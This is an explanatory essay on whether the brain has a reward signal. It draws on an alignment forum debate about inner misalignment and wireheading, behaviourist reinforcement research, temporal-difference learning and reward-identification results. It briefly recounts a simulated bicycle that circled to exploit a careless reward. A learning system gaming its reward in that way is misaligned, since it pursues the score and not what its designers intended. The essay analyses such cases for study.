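# What Counts as a Reward Signal in the Human Brain

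## The dispute and the ideas it depends on

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a piece of code outputs a number, and a learning rule changes the program so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. The number is the reward, and the code that outputs it is the reward function. Programmers write that function, so anyone who has the code can find the reward by reading it.

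Psychologists and neuroscientists also speak of the brain's "reward system" and use it to explain habits, cravings and addiction. But the brain has no source code that specifies which signal is the reward, so anyone who says it is the activity of some of the adult human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons needs a reason for picking those. Researchers disagree about whether a good reason exists. Some hold that the brain plainly has innate signals that train behaviour, and that "reward" needs to mean no more than this. Others reply that the label is arbitrary until someone says what would make it right or wrong.

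### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses and learns. For example, someone who has just moved to a new town passes two bakeries on the way to work. On Monday the newcomer gets a dry roll at the bakery by the station, and on Tuesday a very good one at the bakery on the square. If we score the rolls 2 and 8, those scores are rewards, the newcomer is the agent, and turning left or right at the corner is the action. After a week or two of this, the newcomer turns towards the square without much thought.

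By then the newcomer has also learned a prediction. There is no food at the corner where the road bends towards the square, but reaching it now means that a good roll is probably a few minutes away. In reinforcement learning, this prediction is called value, the reward that the agent still expects to receive from a given situation. Reward and value can differ. If the baker on the square retires and the successor makes bad rolls, the reward drops on the first morning, but the value of the corner stays high until further bad rolls lower it.

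Most algorithms give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 8 counts as 8 now, 7.2 one step later and 6.48 two steps later. The total discounted reward is the sum of all future rewards weighted in this way, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Designers usually want the agent to make this sum as large as possible, but it may well fail to. For example, a newcomer who settles on the bakery on the square after two mornings will never learn of a third, better bakery one street further on.

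The roll and the score also need separate names. The roll is a rewarding outcome, meaning a thing or event in the world or the body that an animal learns to obtain. A reward signal is brain activity that has the same role as the reward number in the program. Everyday speech uses "reward" for both, which rarely matters in conversation but can cause confusion in an argument about mechanism. Suppose a programmer wants a program to win at chess but mistakenly writes code that outputs +1 for every game lost. The program will learn to lose, because the learning rule uses only the number and not the outcome the programmer had in mind.

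A brain could similarly separate an outcome from the signal that does the training. The same roll has less effect on someone who has already eaten four, so whatever the brain computes about it must depend on more than the roll. An electrode in the right place might produce the signal without a roll. Calling food a reward therefore names an outcome without specifying which brain activity does the training.

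### The exchange between Turner and Collman

In 2022 Alex Turner and Joe Collman, who both work on AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people intend), argued in an online forum about what counts as a reward signal in the human brain. They were responding to a post there by Quintin Pope, who had written that human values come from a failure of inner alignment, which occurs when a trained system pursues something other than what its training signal scores. Pope gave two reasons for thinking this describes humans. First, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people do not devote their lives to leaving as many as they can. Second, people are trained by their own reward circuitry, but they do not "wirehead", which means stimulating that circuitry directly and ignoring everything else. Pope took some comfort from this, because it would mean that the only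 process known to have produced human values was an alignment failure, and researchers might study how it works.

Collman asked what inner misalignment could mean for a single person, because misalignment requires an intended goal to deviate from. Turner answered that the goal came from the "steering system", the innate circuitry that issues reward signals in a person's brain. Some people are hedonists, but many are not, and Turner concluded that the non-hedonists are misaligned with their own reward system. In his account, the circuitry encodes its own activation as the objective. A person who does not want to wirehead is therefore not pursuing that objective, and something else must be steering their decisions.

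Collman thought that this took too much for granted. A person receives a lot of input, has impressions, feelings and thoughts, and acts. Collman thought it was silly to pick out some simple part of all that and label it "the reward", though he would allow calling it "a reward". If people do not maximise this activity, learn to maximise it or try to, he could not see how it was like the reward in a reinforcement learning program. In his view, someone who finds that people fail to pursue "the reward" should conclude that the label is in the wrong place. Turner had instead kept the label and concluded that the people were misaligned.

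Collman also argued that natural selection favoured internal signals that raised fitness given how animals actually responded to them, whatever would have happened if the animals had tried to maximise them. He concluded that nothing in the signals' evolutionary history makes maximising them a goal that people fail to meet. He wrote that a "crisp and clear mechanistic notion" of human reward would help, but he did not think there was one, and he asked whether anybody claimed that there was.

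Turner found this reaction puzzling. He thought it clear that the brain has feedback signals beyond those of self-supervised prediction, in which a system predicts its next sensory input and learns from its error. The extra signals evaluate behaviour, strengthen some of it and favour some plans over others. Turner granted that the brain does not literally implement reward as a single number, but he thought this made no difference. Several subsystems with different kinds of feedback would still grade behaviour, and a system trained on those grades could still end up pursuing something else. If the lack of a single number removed the problem, engineers could avoid inner misalignment by never using one, a conclusion he called absurd. For the same reason, he said, his argument did not need a precise notion of human reward.

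In his reply, Collman agreed that the brain has a criterion that evaluates and reinforces behaviour. He objected to saying that it mirrors an agent's reward, because designers train an agent to maximise total discounted reward and nothing trains a brain to do that. The nearest thing he could find in people was "in-the-moment reward". On this account, someone works instead of having fun because the thought of working is more rewarding at that moment, and someone declines to wirehead because the thought of it is unpleasant. But Collman saw no way to measure this quantity except by what the person goes on to do. If they did x rather than y, then x was more rewarding in the moment. He called the notion essentially vacuous because any choice would fit it. Answering him requires a way to identify reward other than by the choice it is supposed to explain.

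Collman also disputed Turner's account of what the steering system encodes. He took the system's objective to be whatever behaviour it tends to produce, and saw no reason to equate that with the highest possible score. Turner answered with an imagined circuit that activates when a person is hungry and their taste buds signal sugar. A child given only lollipops learns to like lollipops, one given only chocolate learns to like chocolate, and one whose taste buds receive only electrical stimulation learns to like that. Under Collman's definition, the circuit seems to have a different objective in each case, although the circuit is the same. Turner preferred to say that the circuit's objective is always its own activation, and that the children differ in what they learned to pursue.

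Collman then added a note to his previous comment calling it "at least mildly confused" and allowing that he might have missed Turner's point, but he kept his conclusion. He argued that to speak of inner misalignment, one must first be able to say that under certain learning conditions, a system would come to maximise some quantity given enough learning. One can then show that the system learned to pursue a stand-in for that quantity, and so stops maximising it when conditions change. In his view, the first step fails for humans because nothing makes a person try enough possible courses of action, in the right way, to learn to maximise reward. He suspected that little in Pope's and Turner's wider case depended on this, apart from the phrase "inner alignment failure".

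### Three questions in one

Much of the difficulty in the exchange comes from conflating three questions: whether the brain has any reward signal, whether it has exactly one, and whether it maximises that signal. A person can answer yes to the first and no to the other two, or yes to the first two and no to the third.

Turner and Collman disagree less than they seem to about whether the brain has a reward signal. Both accept that something innate in the brain evaluates what a person does and reinforces some of it. But Collman still wants a mechanistic reason for calling that activity reward, one that explains how the activity arises and what it changes in the brain, so that other neural activity could be ruled out. Turner replies that his argument doesn't need a precise notion of reward. He may be right, but that leaves open how to tell a reward signal from a sensation, a prediction or a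 motor command.

Calling something "the reward" assumes that there is only one. A designer could build a robot with one score for its battery and another for collisions, let each score train a different part of the control system, and never add them together. The robot would have two reward signals, and neither would be "the reward". Collman's use of "a reward" and Turner's remark about many subsystems are both compatible with a brain like this. Finding several signals in the brain would therefore count against a single master number, but it would not show that the brain has no reward signals.

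Maximisation is the hardest idea to separate from reward because it is in the textbook definition. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) quotes that definition, which describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The phrase describes the procedure's purpose, which a learner may not achieve. The newcomer who never finds the third bakery has still learned from reward, and a program that gets stuck on a mediocre strategy still has a reward function.

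The essay also distinguishes an agent that gets a lot of reward from one that chooses reward over the thing it came with. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it gets lots of reward and reliably makes choices like taking the reward without eating pizza rather than eating pizza without the reward. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which use reward to directly adjust how an agent tends to act, without planning in a model of the world. People do plan, so the essay cannot settle the human case by itself, but it does show what it could mean to learn from a reward signal without pursuing it.

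Neither Turner nor Collman thinks that people maximise reward. Turner considers the gap between the reward signal and what people pursue to be misalignment, while Collman considers it a reason to doubt that the signal should be called a reward signal. Whose view is stronger depends partly on whether one can identify a reward signal without first knowing what the person is trying to do, and that depends on what is in the brain.

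### Where in the brain to look

Four brain regions come up often in research on reward. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and carries out much of perception, memory and planning. The striatum lies beneath it, deep in each hemisphere. It receives input from nearly all of the cortex and helps to select actions and form habits.

The midbrain is lower down, at the top of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. It contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine. Humans have only some hundreds of thousands of these neurons, but their fibres branch very widely, above all in the striatum, where many researchers look first for something like a reward number. The hypothalamus, about the size of an almond, is at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. It monitors body temperature, water, salt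 and energy stores, and drives hunger and thirst.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose writing on the brain Turner cited to Collman, sorts these regions into two groups. He places the cortex and striatum in what he calls the learning subsystem, which learns from scratch during life, and the hypothalamus and brainstem in the steering subsystem, which is mostly innate and guides what the learning subsystem learns. This division is rough, and each region also does much that is unrelated to reward.

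Eating the roll and finding the way back the next day involve all four. Taste signals enter through the brainstem, while the hypothalamus registers how much the newcomer's body needs food. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain may change their firing, and connections in the striatum may change as a result. The next morning the cortex recognises the corner, and the newcomer turns towards the square. A reward signal, if there is one, should occur somewhere between the taste of the roll and the changed connections.

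## Reward as whatever strengthens behaviour

The oldest way of identifying reward is by its effect on behaviour, without looking at the brain. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched hungry cats learn to escape from wooden boxes, and in 1911 he summed up his conclusions as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses in a situation, those that lead to satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when it recurs. Discomfort has the opposite effect. Thorndike did not want the law to depend on what animals feel. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Leo Postman, 1947) recounts that he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep.

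B. F. Skinner, who studied rats pressing levers for food, dropped satisfaction from the definition. In 1938 he defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to change behaviour, which the experimenter determines by observation. A reinforcer, in this sense, is any consequence that makes the preceding behaviour more likely. The good roll is a reinforcer if eating it makes the newcomer turn towards the square more often, regardless of what the newcomer felt or which neurons fired.

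### The charge of circularity

If we say the newcomer now turns towards the square because the roll was a reinforcer, our only evidence that the roll was a reinforcer is that the newcomer now turns towards the square. Postman put this complaint as a parody of Thorndike: the animal does what it does because it does it. He granted the parody was probably not entirely fair. But he thought experimenters could usually find out what satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, and that they could not then give satisfaction as the cause of the learning. Thorndike and his colleagues had assumed that hearing "Right" or winning a little money satisfied the people they tested.

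Thorndike eventually proposed that a satisfying event sets off an unknown reaction of neurons, which strengthens the connections it reaches. He called it the "O.K. reaction". Postman objected to this early candidate for a reward signal on the same grounds. The reaction had no measurable properties, and almost any situation could produce it, so a researcher could not infer that it had occurred until the learning had taken place.

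Collman's complaint about "in-the-moment reward" is also that the only evidence for the cause is its supposed effect. But Thorndike's satisfaction comes after one act and explains later ones, whereas in-the-moment reward is supposed to explain the same choice that is the evidence for it.

### Meehl's reply

In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* that the law had many difficulties but was not circular. He distinguished circular definitions, which explain a term using other terms that depend on it, from circular proofs, which assume their own conclusion. Skinner's definition of reinforcement is not circular in the first sense, because one can say what a stimulus, a response and an increase in strength are without mentioning reinforcement. As for the second, Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law by assuming it. Psychologists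 on both sides were still running experiments to test the law, which would make no sense if they thought it true by definition.

Meehl admitted that this does not quite remove the unease. Something always changes after an animal acts, if only the sensations from its own muscles. Whenever a behaviour becomes more frequent, it therefore seems that one could pick some such change and declare it the reinforcer. He considered three ways to define reinforcement without mentioning learning, and rejected them all:

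- Pleasure would leave out people's unconscious motives, and researchers cannot establish it in simpler animals.
- The things that animals find rewarding seem to have no physical property in common.
- Nobody could give "even the vaguest specification" of what all reinforcing events in the nervous system share.

He therefore went back to behaviour and imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. At first the rat turns each way about equally often, but after many runs it almost always turns right. The Martian lists what a right turn brings about. The rat twists its body to the right and ends up nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also ends up in a box with knots in the wood and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

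The Martian then varies these things systematically with more rats. Changing the wall, the direction or the box makes no difference as long as the seeds are there. Without the seeds, and with nothing in their place, no preference develops. The seeds work poorly on some days, and the Martian traces this to how long ago the rat last ate.

This is still a fact about one behaviour in one maze. But the Martian then gives seeds to hungry rats after they press levers, pull chains or roll marbles, and these behaviours also become more frequent. Meehl called such a reinforcer "trans-situational". This avoids circularity because the Martian learns from the maze that seeds are a reinforcer, and can use that finding to make a prediction, which could turn out to be false, about how seeds will affect lever pressing before any rat has pressed a lever.

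Meehl turned this into two general laws. Under his weak law of effect, all reinforcers are trans-situational, meaning that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen every other. A response is learnable if any experience can make it stronger, so this definition does not mention reinforcement either. Meehl allowed exceptions where a stronger response interferes. For example, it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food. Otherwise, a stimulus that strengthened one learnable response but not another would count against the law.

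The strong law holds that every learned increase in a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer. Meehl called this a "rash inductive leap", and it was the main dispute at the time. Critics pointed to experiments on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze without food and then made far fewer errors once food appeared, as if they had already learned the layout. Meehl replied that the large drop in errors came after a reinforcer, so the strong law survived as he had worded it. But he conceded that a law that specified no amounts or times would be hard to refute.

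Meehl compared reinforcement with ordinary explanations. If someone asks why a door keeps closing and is told that it has a spring on the other side, nobody calls the answer circular, although people learned what springs do by watching them. Physicists can define force as whatever accelerates mass, but they still had to discover that an electric current exerts a force on a compass needle. Psychologists have to discover reinforcers in the same way. Meehl mentioned a preliminary finding by Wilse Webb that the click of an empty food dispenser could reinforce behaviour in animals that had never had a chance to associate it with food. No one would have known this from the definition of a reinforcer.

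Meehl's reply also shows why Collman is right to call in-the-moment reward vacuous. A person's choice to work can be evidence about reward if it leads to a prediction about something else, such as what the person will learn to do next week in order to be allowed to work. In-the-moment reward, as Collman describes it, leads to no such prediction. Other ways of inferring reward from behaviour need not share this fault.

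### Predicting a reinforcer before any learning

The Martian has to run at least one learning experiment for each new reinforcer. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, the psychologist David Premack (1959) proposed a rule for predicting what will reinforce without such an experiment. He treated the reinforcer as an activity, such as eating, rather than a stimulus, such as food. The experimenter gives an animal free access to two activities and measures how much it does of each. Under the rule, access to activity A will reinforce activity B if and only if the animal does more of A than of B. Hungry rats eat more readily than they press bars, so eating reinforces bar pressing.

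The rule implies that eating can itself be reinforced in anyone who would rather do something else. Premack tested this on a first-grade class of 33, who had 15 minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser that gave out chocolates one at a time. About 61% of the children played pinball more times than they ate chocolates, and he classed the rest as "eaters". Three or four days later, some of the pinball players had to eat a chocolate before each play, and they ate a median of 19 more chocolates than in the first session. Pinball players who could play freely ate only 4 more. Eaters who had to play pinball to get chocolate played a median of 9 more times, while eaters with free access to chocolate showed no median increase.

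The experimenter had to prompt children who did nothing for three minutes, so some needed help to discover the arrangement. Even so, eating chocolate reinforced playing pinball in some children, and the reverse was true in others.

In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963), Premack tested Meehl's weak law directly. He gave four monkeys a plunger, a lever, a door and a horizontal lever, and counted how often they used each in an hour. One monkey, Chicko, had clear preferences, with average counts of 78 for the plunger, 270 for the lever, 382 for the door and 543 for the horizontal lever. Premack then locked one device and let the monkey unlock it by using another. When the plunger unlocked the door, Chicko's use of the plunger rose from 78 to 214. When the horizontal lever unlocked the door, use of the horizontal lever fell from 543 to 424. Access to the door therefore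 reinforced one activity but not the other. Premack tried nine pairs of devices with Chicko, and use of the unlocking device rose in all five where the rule predicted a rise and in none of the other four.

Most of the support comes from this one animal. Willy, another monkey, had almost no preferences and showed no reinforcement, which fits the rule. But the other two gave mixed results. Gimbel used the horizontal lever 424 times an hour and the plunger 131 times, yet making the plunger unlock the horizontal lever reduced plunger use to 82. Premack ran these sessions one day apart, whereas he had left four days between sessions with the same device when he took the first counts, so the monkeys may have been tiring of the devices. This could also explain part of the fall in Chicko's use of the horizontal lever, but not why Chicko's plunger use nearly tripled under the same spacing.

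A defender of Meehl could also object that Premack had not shown that Chicko's use of the horizontal lever was learnable in Meehl's sense, because neither of the two devices he tried as a reward increased it. Better evidence would come from two activities that can each reinforce the other in the same animal, depending on how they are arranged.

### Where the rules disagree

In 1974, William Timberlake and James Allison proposed a rule that predicts this, which they called response deprivation. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, explain that it begins with the same free session as Premack's rule. If carrying on as before under the new arrangement would leave the animal with less of the rewarding activity than usual, the animal should do more of the required activity to recover some of what it has lost. This applies regardless of which activity the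 animal does more of in the free session.

Suppose an experimenter demands an amount I of one activity in exchange for an amount C of another, and that in the free session the animal does Oi of the required activity and Oc of the other. An animal that keeps doing Oi of the required activity earns Oi × C/I of the other. This is less than the usual amount Oc whenever

I/C > Oi/Oc.

When the inequality holds, the rule predicts that the required activity will increase. If it is reversed, and the animal has to take all the access it earns, the animal gets more of the rewarding activity than it wants. The rewarding activity then works as a punishment, and the animal should do less of the required activity.

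For example, suppose a child with a free hour colours for 40 minutes and does arithmetic for 10. Under Premack's rule, colouring can reinforce arithmetic, but arithmetic can never reinforce colouring. Now suppose the teacher requires 8 minutes of colouring for each minute of arithmetic, twice the child's usual ratio of 4 to 1. Colouring for the usual 40 minutes would earn only 5 minutes of arithmetic, half the usual amount, while colouring for 48 minutes would earn 6. The response deprivation rule therefore predicts that arithmetic will reinforce colouring, even though the child spends more time colouring when left alone.

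The rules can also disagree in the other direction. If one minute of arithmetic earns 5 minutes of colouring, the usual 10 minutes of arithmetic would earn 50 minutes, which is more than the child wants. Premack's rule still predicts more arithmetic, but the response deprivation rule does not.

| Required activity | Access earned | Probability rule (1959) | Response deprivation rule (1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
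| 1 minute of arithmetic | 1 minute of colouring | More arithmetic | More arithmetic |
| 1 minute of arithmetic | 5 minutes of colouring | More arithmetic | No increase |
| 1 minute of colouring | 1 minute of arithmetic | No increase | No increase |
| 8 minutes of colouring | 1 minute of arithmetic | No increase | More colouring |

The rules agree whenever the exchange is one for one. Premack mostly used one-for-one exchanges, so his successful predictions fit both rules.

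Edward Konarski and colleagues ran almost the same comparison with schoolchildren in 1980. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that the children coloured far more than they did arithmetic when they could do either. The experimenters then let the children do arithmetic only in exchange for colouring, at a rate that would leave them short of arithmetic, and the children coloured more to get it. In 1985 Konarski's group tried both directions with special education students, using arithmetic and writing. Whichever activity the exchange made scarce, the students did more of the other to get it. This happened even when the scarce activity was the one they did less of in the free session, which Premack's rule cannot explain.

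Other experiments support the same conclusion. Whitman, Johnson and colleagues (1982), in *Response deprivation, reinforcement, and instrumental academic performance in an EMR classroom*, put four children with intellectual disabilities on two schedules each for mathematics and reading, only one of which involved response deprivation. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan cite this as one of several classroom studies in which the terms of the schedule mattered. They also describe a 1979 experiment by Timberlake and Wozny with rats, in which the experimenters did not change how long the rats went without food outside the sessions. When food was scarce relative to running in a wheel, the rats ran more to get food, and when running was scarce, they ate more to get to the wheel. Each activity could therefore be learned and could reinforce the other, which answers the objection to Premack's monkey experiment.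 Timberlake was reviewing his own theory, but the reversals are hard to explain under either of the older accounts.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Both Premack's rule and response deprivation answer Postman's charge of circularity more fully than Meehl could. An experimenter can measure what a child does in a free hour, predict which exchange will increase colouring, and test the prediction the next day. The experimenter is still measuring the child's choices, but uses them to predict behaviour under a different arrangement, so the explanation does not just repeat what it explains.

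A drawback of this definition is that nothing is a reinforcer in itself. In the example, arithmetic reinforces colouring at 8 minutes to one but not at one to one, even though the child and the arithmetic are the same. If "reward" means "reinforcer", a list of the things that reward people would also have to specify the exchange on offer and what they would do without it. This supports Collman's suspicion of "the reward", at least for outcomes. It does not show that the brain lacks a common signal, because one signal could respond to different outcomes as circumstances change.

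An increase in behaviour also does not show what caused it inside the brain. The child who colours more to get arithmetic may have understood the exchange and made a plan, without any signal having strengthened colouring. Other consequences may work by giving information. Postman describes experiments by Edward Tolman and colleagues suggesting that "Right", "Wrong" and even electric shocks can signal which response is correct, whether or not they satisfy or annoy anyone. A researcher who sees only that a sound strengthens lever pressing also cannot tell whether the sound's power to do so is innate or learned. Clark Hull held that primary reinforcement depends on reducing a bodily need, and thought that other stimuli became reinforcing through repeated association with it.

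Critics of Thorndike also asked how a consequence could act on a response that was already over. The newcomer, for example, tastes the roll several minutes after turning at the corner. Thorndike suggested that some physical trace of the connection persists long enough for the satisfying event to strengthen it. Postman regarded this and the rival proposals as speculation that nobody could yet test. Behaviour shows that the consequence changed what the animal did later, but it doesn't show what persisted between the response and the consequence.

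Meehl accepted that his explanations left out these intermediate steps, but he described an experiment that would begin to supply them. Suppose a rat turns right more and more often, with no external change to explain it. Perhaps the sensation of turning right is itself reinforcing. An experimenter could block the sensation and see whether the increase stops, and could also produce it artificially after the rat lifts a paw and see whether the rat lifts the paw more often. The same test would work for a signal in the brain if someone could identify which signal to block or produce.

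## The place of reward in a learning algorithm

Before researchers can block a brain signal or produce it artificially, as Meehl suggested doing with a sensation, they have to choose which signal to try. Learning programs make that choice easier by giving some idea of what a reward signal does once it arrives. A programmer looks for the reward in such a program by tracing where the program uses the number, rather than by asking how it feels or what the program ends up doing.

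### The reward slot

Byrnes defines a reward function as whatever function sits in the reward slot of the reinforcement learning algorithm in question. He gave this definition in an online discussion with someone who asked whether reward is what counts as success for an agent or only evidence of success. If it were only evidence, the agent would pursue some hidden quantity and treat each reward as a noisy measurement of it, so tampering with the reward would just make the agent's information less accurate. Byrnes did not think he had to choose. Under his definition, one first identifies the function in the reward slot. How the trained agent relates to that function's output is a separate question whose answer depends on the algorithm.

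Temporal-difference learning is a simple algorithm whose reward slot is easy to find. Whenever the agent moves from one situation to the next, the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the situation the agent leaves and s′ is the one it enters. V(s) and V(s′) are the values the agent currently assigns to them, r is the reward on this step, and γ is the discount factor. δ (delta) is the reward prediction error, which is positive if the step went better than the agent predicted and negative if it went worse. The algorithm then adds αδ to V(s), where α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience moves the prediction. Many algorithms also use δ to make the agent's last action more or less likely in future.

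Suppose an animal hears a tone, then finds food, and eating the food brings a reward of 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the tone and the food both start with a value of 0. The end of the trial always has a value of 0. On the first trial, the step from the tone to the food brings no reward, and the food has no value yet, so δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the animal eats, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the food rises to 0.5.

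On the second trial, the step from the tone to the food again brings no reward, but now leads to a situation with a value of 0.5. This gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the value of the tone rises to 0.25. Eating gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the animal half expected the reward, and the value of the food situation rises to 0.75.

After many more trials, both values are close to 1 and both errors are close to 0, although eating still brings a reward of 1 every time. r and δ therefore behave quite differently, but someone searching the brain for "the reward" could easily mistake one for the other, because many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons carry something like δ.

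The tone gained value even though the step that followed it never brought a reward. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto (2012) compares this with secondary reinforcement, the learned kind that Hull described. In the algorithm, a rise in predicted reward has the same effect as a reward.

### Two rewards that produce the same errors

Even a researcher who recorded δ perfectly on every step could not determine r from it, because a different reward combined with different starting values can produce exactly the same errors.

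To see why, give each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), where Φ is the Greek letter phi. Now change the reward on every step from r to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and lower every value V(s) by Φ(s). The new error is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Every term with Φ cancels, which leaves the old error. The two learners therefore adjust their values by the same amount. Their values still differ by Φ, so their next errors are also equal.

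In the example, let Φ be 1 for the food situation and 0 for everything else. The step from the tone to the food gains 1. Eating, which leads from the food to the end of the trial, loses 1, so its reward falls to 0. The reward has moved from the food to the moment when the tone gives way to food. The food situation now starts with a value of −1. Each cell of the table shows the reward plus the value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one.

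| Step | Reward at the food | Reward at the tone, food starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, tone to food | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + (−1) − 0 = 0 |
| Trial 1, food to end | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Trial 2, tone to food | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + (−0.5) − 0 = 0.5 |
| Trial 2, food to end | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 |

If we place the reward at the tone, eating is neutral. The animal learns from eating only because it initially expected something bad and was wrong. The prediction errors are consistent with this description, though it may seem a perverse way to describe a meal.

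*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) introduced a way for engineers to give a program extra rewards as hints without changing which behaviour is best. Careless hints can change the best behaviour. Toryn Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, quotes a report on a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The paper's extra rewards take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. They prevent this circling because, with γ = 1, any gain on one part of a loop is lost on the rest.

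Ng and his colleagues proved that such rewards never change which behaviour is best, because they lower the value of every action in a situation by the same amount. They also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

Their proof concerns the best behaviour, which an animal may never reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that the equivalence also holds throughout learning. It compared a learner that gets the extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with different values. If the two have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their values. They also choose each action with the same probability, provided that their choices depend only on differences between the values of the available actions, as in most algorithms.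 An animal that left a place whenever its value fell below a fixed level would be an exception, because adding a constant to all the values there would change when it left.

Klassen points out in slides that in the extreme case, where Φ equals the true value of every situation, there is nothing left to learn. In the example, this choice of Φ moves the reward of 1 to the arrival of the tone, and the values of the tone and the food are 0 from then on. An animal that has learned what the tone predicts therefore produces the same errors as one that has an innate reward for the tone and has learned nothing, so a record of δ would not show which animal it came from.

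### What choices leave open

A researcher who sees only choices has even less evidence about the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. They suggested that the method could be used to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. But the set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every behaviour is then equally good.

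Less than perfect choices contain more information, because they also show how strongly someone prefers one action to another. Suppose that the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the rewards that fit such choices. One can assign any value ν(s) to each situation, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed choices:

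r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and E[ν(s′)] is the average value of the next situation. The last two terms have the same form as the extra rewards above, with the sign reversed. Choices in a fixed environment therefore do not determine Φ, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this remains true however rich the data are.

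Watching the same person in several environments can help narrow down which reward functions could explain their behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Feedback about behaviour in one leaves more reward functions possible than feedback in the other. Similarly, if the newcomer moved to a third town with different streets and bakeries, we might be able to rule out some explanations of the turn at the corner.

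A researcher can also make assumptions about the form of the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification* assumes, for example, that the reward function rarely changes. That would not settle the case of the tone and the food, because the reward function never changes in either version. Assuming that reward depends only on the present situation, and not on what follows, would help more. Under that assumption, a reward at the tone would arrive even when no food came, so playing the tone alone would produce an error of 1 in an untrained animal, while a reward at the food would produce none. In the table, however, the reward at the tone comes only if food follows, so leaving out the food would not separate the two versions.

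Choices also reflect both reward and value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method for learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the rewards they receive during each option. Marklund and colleagues proved that the method can return value instead of reward when people compare single steps from the same situation and also consider where each step leads.

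Unlike adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, this mistake can change which behaviour is best. In an example with three situations, the only way to reach a large but rare reward is through a situation where the reward is −1 per step. That situation has high value because it leads to the large reward. A program that maximises the mistaken reward stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

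All of this assumes that people choose well, or nearly so. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They described a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

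For example, the newcomer who turns towards the square may want good rolls and be competent at getting them. Or they may want bad rolls and reliably do the opposite of what would get them. They may instead have no preferences and a planner that turns towards the square regardless. Or they may get a reward of 1 at each moment for whatever they do, and always take the largest immediate reward. This last description is Collman's in-the-moment reward. The proof confirms his suspicion that it is vacuous, because it fits every possible behaviour.

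Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest description doesn't help to find the right one. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does takes hardly more information to specify than the behaviour itself. If we reverse both the sign of a sensible reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description gets only slightly longer. They argued, but did not prove, that sensible descriptions are more complex than the degenerate ones because human biases are so detailed.

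Watching someone learn doesn't avoid the problem either, since the "situation" in the proof can include the person's whole history. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we have to make assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. They thought people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also gave an example in which evidence from inside a person would help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. She matches his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confident play that his hand is even better. These two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we could see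 whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in when it is low.

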